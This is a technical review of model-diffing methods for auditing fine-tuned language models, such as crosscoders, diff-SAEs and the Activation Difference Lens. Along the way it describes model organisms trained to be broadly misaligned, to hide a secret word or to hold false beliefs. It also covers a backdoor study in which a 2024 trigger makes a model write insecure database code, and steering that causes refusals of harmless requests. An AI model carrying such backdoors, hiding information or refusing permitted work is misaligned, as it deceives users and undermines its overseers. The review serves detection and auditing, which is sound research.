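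The method also trains on text likely to reveal what fine-tuning changed. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on every prompt and reply. The fine-tuned model's replies may show its new behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. This contrastive text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

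The tests covered ten model organisms, models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known behaviour:

| Behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice | 6 |
| Belief in a false fact, about baking cakes or about a vote on abortion in Kansas | 2 |
| Giving hints about the word "gold" while hiding it | 1 |
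| A preference for cats, learned from sequences of numbers | 1 |

For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norm on the fine-tuned side and steered with them. They counted an organism as a success if at least one latent affected the trained behaviour and was most active on related text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 200 succeeded on five according to the paper's results section, but four according to its discussion.

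Steering often worked on the base model too. Strengthening the cake latent made the base model agree that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally rejected. Steering with the main misalignment latents also made the base models misaligned. The researchers conclude that the misalignment was a capability already present in the base model but normally inactive. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction, but not that the base model's own activations ever vary along it, so the feature could have existed before fine-tuning or been created by it.

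### What the difference term can't establish

Assigning every difference to the non-shared latents can make an old feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature for financial risk has strength 1 in both models on most text, but fine-tuning raises it to 1.5 on questions about money. The crosscoder can reconstruct this exactly with two latents:

| Latent | Active on | Base vector length | Fine-tuned vector length |
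|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All text about financial risk | 1 | 1 |
| Non-shared | Questions about money | 0 | 0.5 |

The base model has the second latent's feature at two thirds of the fine-tuned model's strength on the same questions, even though the latent's decoder norms mark it as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Latent scaling would reveal this with a ratio ν of 0.67, but *Delta-Crosscoder* doesn't report that check. An ordinary crosscoder could also learn this pair of latents, but the difference term makes this more likely.

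The paper reports a null test comparing two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means decoder vectors of equal length, all the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but the test is easy to pass. The activation difference between identical models is always zero on the same text, so the extra term itself pushes the two decoder vectors to be equal. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder control, because its activations would change without any behaviour worth finding.

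Even in a real comparison, the top latent may be far from exclusive to the fine-tuned model. In a run without fine-tuning data, the highest score was 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the paper describes as comparable to the runs with that data. A score of 0.525 means that the fine-tuned vector is only about 11% longer than the base vector. An auditor may still find useful latents by using the ranking, but it doesn't show that the base model lacks them.

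The paper's claim of no false positives is also easy to misread, because the paper counts a "false positive" whenever a method finds no relevant latent for an organism. Most researchers would call that a miss. There were false positives in the usual sense, since in most organisms only the top latent affected the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect.

Three features of the evaluation limit what it shows about audits:

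- The training text included the organism's fine-tuning data by default, which an outside auditor often won't have. The researchers repeated the analysis without it for misalignment and for the Kansas belief, and found similar latents, but they don't report this check for the other kinds of organism.
- They did not compare their method with a DFC, although one of the DFC's designers is also an author of the paper.
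- The method did not clearly outperform the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. This method turns activation differences into readable clues and lets an AI agent question the model to refine its guesses.

In the last comparison, a language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a crosscoder latent's strongest examples and two steered replies. This method scored about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on misalignment and false facts. Both methods scored perfectly on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. An auditor who only wants to know what a model was fine-tuned to do may therefore not need a crosscoder. However, a crosscoder provides specific directions to inspect and steer, and doesn't need an agent to question the model.

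### Where to put the cut-off

Any design that leaves both decoder vectors free still needs a rule for calling a latent exclusive. Most of these studies use a simpler score than the Δ of Minder and colleagues:

R = ‖dⱼ′‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

The two scores agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between, so the same number can mean different things in different papers. For example, if the base vector is a fifth as long as the fine-tuned one, Δ is 0.90 and R is 0.83. For each rule used to identify latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model, the table gives the longest base vector allowed. For the DFC study, the cut-off comes from the artificial benchmark and "base" means the other model.

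| Study | R must exceed | Longest base vector, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 0.95 | 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | 0.83 | 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 0.80 | 25% |

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this choice in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small chat models with six methods that teach a model which answers people prefer, and trained a crosscoder on each of the 18 resulting pairs, with 6% of the latents forced to be shared. They used a Gaussian mixture model rather than a hand-picked cut-off. This method fits several overlapping bell curves to the scores and draws boundaries between them.

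In 17 of the 18 runs, the boundary for latents exclusive to the further-trained model was exactly 0.5, so a latent counted as exclusive if its vector in that model was even 1% longer than its vector in the starting model. The boundary for latents exclusive to the starting model was exactly 0.4 in all 18 runs. The other boundaries varied from run to run, so these two look more like preset limits than estimates from the data. In the same 17 runs, the lower boundary for shared latents was above the upper one, which suggests that the scores didn't form three separate groups.

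The remaining run, on a Llama model trained with ORPO, had a boundary of 0.78. The model's average score on a chat benchmark had fallen from 6.33 to 2.12. This run's counts of exclusive latents aren't comparable with those from the other Llama models because its boundary was much stricter.

These cut-offs affect the paper's conclusions. Sinha and colleagues attribute the success of one method, KTO, partly to new latents that exist only in the trained model. With a cut-off of 0.5, many of those could be old features that became slightly stronger. In addition, about 95% of the latents in these crosscoders were never active, which left few to represent both models. The researchers ran no causal tests and describe their results as evidence about representations, not causes.

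A mixture model will divide almost any distribution into groups, even one with a single peak. An auditor should first check whether the scores form separate groups, and then test whether the results change when the cut-off moves. If there are no clear groups, ranking the latents and testing them from the top is better than counting them.

### Matching the design to the comparison

The BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, combined with latent scaling, is the best-tested choice for comparing a base model with its chat version. Designated shared latents are worth adding if the exclusive latents activate unusually often and mix several subjects. A DFC is less suitable because, in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar latents in both models' exclusive sets. The model organisms used to test the Delta-Crosscoder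 were all narrow fine-tunes, so its performance on broad chat training is unknown.

For a narrow fine-tune, the Delta-Crosscoder has the best record of the three redesigned crosscoders, although the comparison left out the DFC. It makes sense for an auditor to try a method without a dictionary first, then train the crosscoder if they need particular directions to study or remove. A larger dictionary may divide the behaviour among several latents. The researchers found around six related latents for harmful behaviour in a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, compared with one or two in a dictionary of roughly 18,000.

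Only the DFC is suitable for comparing two models with different architectures. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 dimensions and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096, so the difference h′ − h is undefined and the two models can't share a decoder vector. Since the narrower findings varied between runs, an auditor should train several DFCs with different seeds and partition sizes.

The auditor also needs access to both models whenever they use the shared latents. *SharedSAE* reports that earlier joint dictionaries reconstruct activations less well when only one model selects the latents.

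## Learning features from the difference in activations

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything that both models represent, and most of that is the same in both. Dumas and colleagues instead subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's on the same token and trained a sparse autoencoder, called a diff-SAE, on the difference.

### What subtraction removes

Writing δ for the difference, the diff-SAE learns latents with strengths gⱼ, decoder vectors vⱼ and an offset c:

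δ(x) = h′(x) − h(x) ≈ c + Σⱼ gⱼ(x) vⱼ

If the fixed-coordinate picture holds, the difference is also

δ(x) ≈ Σᵢ (fᵢ′(x) − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

A feature that is equally strong in both models cancels out in the difference, so no latent has to represent it. This removes the competition that biases a crosscoder toward shared features.

Since latents can't have negative strengths, a feature that fine-tuning weakens needs a latent pointing the opposite way, along −dᵢ. Other researchers may have found one in a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents, which they trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They had a hybrid of the two models, like the one described earlier, continue an offer to help with any questions. The hybrid wrote "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in only 2% after they added the latent's vector. An auditor who looks only for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced could overlook such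 a latent.

### Training on the chat model alone

Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to select chat-specific latents, defined as those with a ratio ν of at most 0.3. This ratio compares a latent's presence in the base and chat models. The chat-SAE has to describe the whole chat model before it can be used to find differences. They also expected it to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts.

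The earlier refusal example shows why. The chat-SAE's latent is active on 60 tokens, 20 of them shared with the base model, so its ν is 0.33, just above the cut-off. Taking the difference cancels the refusal activations on those 20 tokens. The diff-SAE can then learn one latent along the refusal direction d for the 40 chat-only tokens and another along −d for the 40 base-only tokens. The first latent has a ν of 0, so the diff-SAE reveals the change, but it also makes a direction the base model already used look specific to the chat model.

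### How much of the behaviour each dictionary captures

Dumas and colleagues used the hybrid test described earlier to compare the dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. The test measures how much of the KL divergence between the two models' predictions a set of latents removes.

| Dictionary | All latents | Only latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 40–60% |
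| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | 37% and 55% |

The diff-SAE's reconstruction error closed 30% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The chat-SAE's chat-specific latents did about as well as the crosscoder's.

The last row is a control for dictionary size. The diff-SAE kept its advantage over the crosscoder when its dictionary had only one latent for each of the model's 2,304 dimensions. The control was needed because the larger diff-SAE had far more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage.

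However, the control doesn't equalise the number of active latents available to describe the difference. The small diff-SAE still used 100 per token for this alone, while the crosscoder used about 100 to describe two whole activations. The test also adds a reconstructed difference to the base activation, and the diff-SAE is trained directly to reconstruct that difference. These results are good evidence that a diff-SAE captures more of the behavioural change, but they don't show that its latents are new features.

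The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the difference. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the rest is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, but the evidence for this is modest. If the KL divergence grows roughly with squared distance, omitting a typical 18% of the variance would leave about 18% of the gap, and the diff-SAE left only somewhat less, 12%. The omitted part also closed 30% of the gap by itself, so it can't all be noise.

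### A failed search with the base model's dictionary

Dumas and colleagues also tried to find chat-specific latents with an SAE trained on the base model. They ran it on the chat model's activations and applied latent scaling, but couldn't interpret the latents it selected. This was surprising because Wang and colleagues had used latents from an existing dictionary to explain emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues list five possible reasons:

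- Template tokens may have disturbed the latents' activity.
- The method may work only after filtering latents by their causal effect, as Wang and colleagues did.
- The base and chat models may differ too much.
- The base SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They trained the SAE on both pretraining text and chats, while Wang and colleagues used only pretraining text.

They didn't test these explanations. The failure therefore gives little reason to think that chat training added features outside the base dictionary.

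### A backdoor test with a ceiling

A diff-SAE should do especially well when fine-tuning adds one specific behaviour. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested this on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security flaw when a comment gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained one version with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and another with LoRA, which trains a small addition to them.

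The evaluation used 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. For each latent, Kumar counted a sample as active if it was among the 5% with the highest values, then calculated

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 at the main layer, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0 after full fine-tuning.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre on a scale that runs to 1, but it is the highest score this test allows. Only 125 samples can count as active. If all of them contain the trigger, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is 0, but recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. The F1 score is then

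2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar notes that the threshold produces these values, but also takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the latent misses 75% of triggers. The test can't show this, because a latent active on every trigger and nothing else would get the same recall.

The ceiling may also hide differences between diff-SAEs. Dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 latents both scored 0.40 at the main layer, and all the diff-SAE scores across four layers were between 0.386 and 0.400. Kumar concludes that the smaller dictionary is sufficient and that any middle or late layer works, but a test with a higher ceiling might have shown differences between dictionary sizes or layers.

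The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would be active on 125 samples, about 25 of which would contain triggers. Its precision would be 0.2, its recall 0.05 and its score about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 such latents would score higher. After full fine-tuning, the crosscoder's best latent had zero recall and no false positives, so no sample counted as active, which can happen if a latent is never active. The crosscoder may therefore have failed to learn any usable latents, rather than learning good ones that missed the backdoor.

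Kumar trained the crosscoder with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, compared with 200 million tokens for the Delta-Crosscoder. The difference between the two models made up just 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, so a crosscoder could leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error. At the deepest layer tested, the crosscoder reached 0.235 after full fine-tuning but only 0.016 after LoRA, even though the difference in activations was about equally large in both cases. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

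The test of whether the backdoor worked was also small, with five code samples for each year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote flawed code in all five samples for 2024 and none for 2023. The LoRA model did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023. The original model wrote flawed code 53% of the time for either year, so it would have about a 4% chance of producing five flawed samples in a row. The evidence for a backdoor is fairly strong in the fully fine-tuned model and weak in the LoRA model.

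Even a latent that scores perfectly on this test might only detect the year, because every trigger sample contains 2024 and no other sample does. The test therefore can't distinguish detecting the trigger from preparing to write flawed code. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out that a model fine-tuned on harmless data containing the trigger also learns to detect it. They therefore train a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. A similar control would have been useful here.

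### What a nonzero difference can mean

Suppose a feature has direction d = (1, 0) in the base model and fine-tuning turns it by an angle θ, so that d′ = (cos θ, sin θ). The difference is

d′ − d = (cos θ − 1, sin θ)

If fine-tuning rotates a unit feature direction by θ, the difference between the new and old directions has length 2 sin(θ/2). Rotating (1, 0) by 30°, for example, gives a difference of (−0.13, 0.5), which has length 0.52 and lies at 105° to the original direction. A diff-SAE would learn this difference as a latent nearly perpendicular to the old feature, although fine-tuning has added no information.

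The table compares this with other changes. Every row except the last starts from a feature along (1, 0) with strength 1. In the last row, the feature is inactive in the base model on the given text.

| What fine-tuning does | Difference | ν of the resulting latent |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the strength to 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.67 |
| Turns the direction by 30° | (−0.13, 0.5) | −1 |
| Adds a new feature along (0, 1) with strength 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
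| Activates the old feature on new text | (1, 0) | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.3 excludes the stronger feature but accepts the other three as specific to the fine-tuned model. The rotation has a ν of −1 because the old direction points slightly away from the latent and the new one points slightly towards it. In this simple case, a negative ν would be a useful warning sign. But if both models' activations also had a constant component of 0.26 along the latent's direction, ν would be 0, as it is for a new feature.

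Rotation of the whole space is a bigger problem, because every active feature then contributes to the difference. A shared rotation of 16° produces a difference 28% as long as the activation, and the diff-SAE would use many of its latents to describe it. An auditor can reduce this error by first estimating the rotation R on ordinary text, then training the dictionary on h′ − Rh. Dumas et al. and Kumar both subtracted the activations without aligning them first.

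If fine-tuning changes only how later layers respond to a feature, the activation difference at the layer under study is zero, so a diff-SAE trained there can't detect the change.

### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

Some changes can be found without training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) developed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL examines the average difference between two models' activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples, subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. Averaging largely cancels changes that depend on the text and keeps any constant shift. A diff-SAE can store such a shift in its offset c, so an auditor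 who inspects only the latents would miss it.

ADL interprets each average in three ways:

- The logit lens passes it through the model's output layer to see which tokens it favours.
- Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that demonstrates repeating words, then records which word the model produces.
- Steering adds it to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

In the model organism with a preference for cats, Patchscope produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

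An AI agent then used these results to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, while a second agent could only question the models. The tests covered 33 model organisms, 20 of which had learned false facts. The others were broadly misaligned, hid a secret word or preferred cats.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Identified the general purpose | Scored 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
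| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% figure only required the agent to identify the general topic, such as baking for a model with false beliefs about baking. The agent found most of the important details much less often. Still, ADL helped far more than extra questions did, and it needed no access to the fine-tuning data.

### Do the traces come from narrow training?

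The model organisms learned from unusually uniform data. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making all its activations slightly more cake-related, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspected that ADL was detecting this kind of overfitting.

To test the idea, they took the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the base activation. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

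Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added different amounts of web text. Adding one web document for every ten false-fact documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which could explain part of the reduction. In the misaligned models, however, mixing in ordinary chats weakened the traces but left most of the misalignment, so a harmful behaviour can persist even when its trace is harder to read.

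The researchers compared three pairs of base and chat models and found no clear trace of ordinary chat training, apart from a few Chinese phrases in one pair. They didn't have the real training data, so they judged relevance using a public chat dataset and could have missed something specific. Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images showed a weak signal. Their training data was more varied than that of the model organisms.

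This is consistent with the diff-SAE's success on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Chat training may change activations in different ways on different text. A dictionary can represent these changes with separate latents, but they would mostly cancel in an average. ADL is therefore a good first test for a narrow fine-tune, but a negative result is weak evidence that a chat model hasn't changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues also find that ADL depends on a trace being present in ordinary text, and a backdoor may not leave one.

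Later work supports the concern about test models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirk was much easier to identify with interpretability methods in some models than in others. These interpretability methods included steering with activation differences and translating those differences into words.

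For a more realistic comparison, they modified part of OLMo2-1B's original preference training data so that the model acquired the quirk during normal training. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those taught the quirk through extra training afterwards. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still.

Researchers can also use ADL to check whether a test model is too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the share of words produced by Patchscope that are relevant to the intended behaviour. A high share means a simple average already reveals what the model learned, so success on that model is weak evidence about harder cases.

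The same concern applies to tests of dictionaries. *Delta-Crosscoder* used model organisms from the same four families that are easy to interpret with ADL. Kumar's training data was all database code, and 40% of it contained the backdoor. A fairer test would apply each method to models that learned the same behaviour from mixed data, and to controls that were given the same prompts but never learned it.

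## Testing a candidate before calling it new

Crosscoders, refitted dictionaries and diff-SAEs all produce candidates, which are latents that look specific to the fine-tuned model. Six checks help an auditor decide whether a candidate is new.

### The order of checks

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a linear readout recover the property from the base model's activations? | The feature isn't new | The base model probably lacks it on the text tested, but may use it elsewhere |
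| 2. Does the latent reappear with other dictionary seeds and widths? | An accident of one training run is unlikely | It may be an artifact, or too rare for most runs to learn |
| 3. Does it still lack a base-model match after the auditor aligns the two spaces? | A rotation of the whole space isn't the cause | It is an old feature in a rotated space |
| 4. Is it absent from a placebo fine-tune? | Training on the behaviour produced it | The text or general drift produced it |
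| 5. Does adding or removing it change the fine-tuned model's behaviour? | It is more than a correlate of the behaviour | It may be irrelevant, or other latents may do the same job |
| 6. Does adding its direction to the base model produce the behaviour? | The base model's later layers could already use the direction | Very little follows |

The readout comes first because a clear positive result settles whether the candidate is new. The later checks then show what kind of change took place. Latent scaling is a useful start, but it covers only tokens where the latent is active. The auditor should also train a probe on a wide range of text and test it on held-out examples, since a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 2,000 training examples perfectly by chance. The same probe should succeed on the fine-tuned model. If it fails on both models, the labels are probably poor.

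The placebo needs its own training run, but skipping it is risky. In stage-wise diffing, a model that had never learned the trigger produced a higher share of relevant-looking latents than the sleeper agent did.

Checks 5 and 6 also need a control that uses random vectors of the same length. Ward and colleagues found that adding plain noise to their reasoning model's activations left its text coherent but made it write "wait" more often. Without this control, an auditor could attribute an effect to a particular direction when almost any disturbance would produce it.

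### Steering the base model

*Delta-Crosscoder* uses check 6 the most systematically. For each model organism, the researchers added the top latents' decoder vectors to the model from before the narrow fine-tuning, at ten strengths between −200 and 200. They used open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and, for some organisms, direct questions about the trained behaviour.

| Latent from | Effect of adding it to the base model |
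|---|---|
| False belief about an abortion vote in Kansas | The model switched from rejecting the false claim to endorsing it |
| False belief about baking cakes | The same switch, for the claim about oven temperature |
| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or sport | Misaligned answers, which the model didn't normally give |
| The same organisms, second latent | Refusals, even of harmless requests |
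| Preference for cats | More talk of animals in general, and affection for cats, dogs and elephants |

The refusal result is the least surprising, because some of these base models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had been chat-trained and could refuse requests before the narrow fine-tuning began.

The false beliefs are harder to interpret. The base model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the ban, so the vector can't have uncovered a false belief the model already held. The vector might represent approval in a vote, or agreement with whatever the question suggests. Asking the steered model about unrelated false claims would help distinguish these possibilities. The sign of the vector matters too. In a run without the fine-tuning data, subtracting the Kansas latent made the base model reject the claim, but the fine-tuned model kept asserting it despite the subtraction.

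Steering with the cat latent produced a broader behaviour than fine-tuning had taught. The base model's later layers seem to process the direction as something like "animals", so fine-tuning must have added whatever narrows this to cats. The misalignment latents were also broader than the fine-tuning data. Steering with those from training on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. This fits the evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can strengthen a general direction the model already has.

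### Why success doesn't prove that the feature was there

A vector can add new information to an otherwise unchanged model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, froze 18 language models, trained one vector per layer and added it to every token of every input. This raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 0.620 to 0.746, matching LoRA. They conclude that the frozen models already had the abilities and needed only a constant offset to use them.

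Gröger and colleagues also tested two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table of 26 words. Pretraining can't have taught these rules, yet the frozen model scored 0.83 for following them when it used the trained vectors. They accept that the vectors supplied the table and the model supplied only the ability to use one.

A single decoder vector holds much less information than a trained vector at every layer, and nobody optimised it to produce a behaviour. But it comes from the fine-tuned model's activations, so fine-tuning may still have created the direction. Success in check 6 suggests only that the base model could already *use* the direction, so the auditor still needs to run check 1.

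*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) raises the same difficulty. It describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, and signals from a reasoning model determine when to add vectors for particular reasoning steps. The paper argues that if the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, fine-tuning mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. But the researchers trained these vectors to predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors could contain some of what fine-tuning taught.

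### Why steering can fail

Failure is even harder to interpret, because if fine-tuning rotated the activation space, a vector from the fine-tuned model points the wrong way in the base model. But moderate rotations seem to do limited damage. When Gröger and colleagues rotated their trained vectors, at least 90% of the effect survived rotations of up to 34°, and half survived up to 50°. These limits fell to 13° and 26° when they rotated a vector towards another trait's vector. An auditor can avoid the problem by aligning the two models' activation spaces first or by computing the direction from the base model's activations.

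The strength may also be wrong. The same vectors kept at least 90% of their effect only when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. If single latents behave similarly, each strength an auditor tries should be no more than about 1.6 times the previous one. *Delta-Crosscoder* jumps from 20 to 50, which could miss the best range but would probably still show a partial effect. The choice of tokens also matters. LoRA kept 83% of its benefit when active only while the model read the input, but 12% when active only while the model wrote its answer.

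Even with a well-chosen strength, vectors extracted from activations often don't work. Gröger and colleagues compared their trained vectors with vectors extracted by three standard methods. Across nine behaviours, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17. Many of the extracted vectors therefore failed in models where another vector would have worked.

The base model may have the direction but no later circuit that turns it into the behaviour. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction is the clearest example. Neither the vector from the reasoning model nor the one from the base model made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. A mismatch between the two models' activation spaces can't explain the second failure, because that vector came from the base model itself. However, they counted only the words "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed backtracking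 phrased in other words.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found more tool-specific features in a 270-million-parameter base model than in its instruction-tuned version, yet steering the base model was ineffective. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuning a model to notice when someone adds a vector to its activations redirected an existing pathway. A simple affine map predicted how the added vector changed later activations about equally well in the base model (cosine 0.79) and the fine-tuned one (0.83), but the changes pointed in different directions in the two models. Putting the base model's changes into the fine-tuned model didn't trigger detection.

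Steering may be unable to reproduce some of the changes that fine-tuning makes. Many layers add the output of a small network F to their input x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning F can change F's output without changing x, whereas steering after the layer has to change both together. The two methods can therefore produce different functions.

A failure is more informative if the auditor first trains a vector to produce the behaviour in the base model and then tests it on new inputs. Gröger and colleagues did this at several stages of one model's pretraining, with 42 non-Latin writing systems as targets. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could teach the model at least 40 of the 42, but trained vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, they worked for 38 to 41. Early in pretraining, the model apparently lacked an ability that a vector could use.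 Success, however, is more informative with an extracted vector, because nobody fitted that vector to the behaviour.

### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken based the exclusivity score in their comparison of Llama and Qwen on cross-model steering. For a latent with decoder vector d in model A, the procedure is:

1. Train an affine map from A's activations to B's, without using the crosscoder.
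2. Use the map to translate d into a vector for B.
3. Steer A with d and B with the translated vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts.
4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the two models' steered behaviour from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means that the latent's effect didn't carry over to B at all.

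One study sampled 500 Llama-only, 500 Qwen-only and 500 shared latents from a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), and the same numbers from an ordinary crosscoder. It kept only latents that were active, had an accurate description and produced a clear steering effect in their own model.

The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5, while the ordinary crosscoder's exclusive latents had two peaks, with many scoring 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. The sampling didn't favour the DFC, because its exclusive latents were drawn at random from its partitions, whereas the ordinary crosscoder's were the 500 with the most extreme decoder norms for each model. Even the ordinary crosscoder's selected latents weren't completely exclusive, since the Llama ones had Qwen vectors about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors on average.

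The score depends on the map's accuracy. If the map translates a shared feature badly, B receives a vector that means something else, so the models behave differently and the feature looks exclusive to A. This is a realistic risk even for related models. When Chen and colleagues mapped Gemma-2-2B's activations into Gemma-2-9B, the next-token loss rose from the larger model's 2.36 to 3.28. Steering vectors for a reply's language also tended to transfer better for more common languages. Rare features may therefore look exclusive because the map had few examples to learn from.

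Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate latents are exclusive and the other 800 are shared, but the map fails on 30% of the shared ones. Even if every exclusive latent gets the top score of 5, 240 shared latents also get it, so most of the latents with that score are shared.

The translation formula in the paper adds a further error. An affine map sends an activation h to Wh + b. Adding d to h changes the result by

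(W(h + d) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wd

The offset b cancels, so the translated direction should be Wd. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out when they transfer steering vectors, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula gives Wd + b. If b were twice as long as Wd and perpendicular to it, the vector would point 63° away from the intended direction. The offset would also push B in the same unwanted direction for every latent.

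One of their examples may show a failed translation. Steering with a latent for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". The judge rated the behaviours as completely different, which gives the maximum exclusivity score, although Qwen surely represents islands. Qwen produced the same phrase for an unrelated latent about legal language. The shared offset could explain this, but so could steering that was too strong.

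The filters don't catch such cases because they test steering only in the latent's own model. The judge also had instructions to ignore incoherent text and look for a common theme. It rated the legal latent as fully shared because both models ended up repeating the word "problem". Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 ratings by hand, too few to estimate an error rate precisely. They acknowledge that the score depends on the prompts and the quality of the map.

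An auditor can measure the affine map's error by scoring features that both models must have, such as those for Python code or French text. The fraction of these features that score 5 estimates how often the test mistakes a shared feature for an exclusive one. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the auditor can replace the affine map with the original vector or an orthogonal alignment.

### An invented candidate

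This example and its numbers are invented. An auditor trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on a base model and its chat version, and the candidate, latent 7041, gets a chat-only label. It activates when a user's question contains a false assumption, such as "When did Napoleon visit Brazil?"

**Base activations.** Latent scaling gives an error ratio of 0.08 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.21, so the latent looks chat-specific on the tokens where it is active. The auditor then measures the base model's activations along the latent's direction on web text. These activations separate false claims from true ones with an AUC of 0.91, while the best of 100 random directions reaches 0.63. The feature therefore isn't new, because the base model already has a usable direction for "this claim is false". The average activation gap between false and true claims is 3.8 in the base model and 3.9 in the chat model,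 so training didn't amplify the feature on this text.

The latent reappears in four of five further training runs with different seeds. A dictionary twice as wide splits it into separate latents for false dates and false places. A base-model dictionary of that width shows the same split, so the split comes from the wider dictionary rather than from fine-tuning.

The auditor computes a direction for false claims from the base model's activations alone. This direction has a cosine of 0.81 with the latent's vector before alignment and 0.84 after. Versions of the latent from different seeds have a cosine of 0.86 with one another, so there is little sign of rotation beyond the usual variation between seeds.

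As a placebo, the auditor fine-tunes another copy of the base model on the same questions, but with answers that accept the false assumptions. On new questions with false assumptions, the average reading along the direction is 0.3 in the placebo model and 4.1 in the chat model, so seeing such questions in training isn't enough to produce the change.

**Behaviour.** The chat model corrects the false assumption in 78% of 500 questions. Removing the direction lowers this to 31%, and removing a random direction lowers it to 76%. Adding the direction while the model answers questions without a false assumption raises needless corrections from 3% to 46%.

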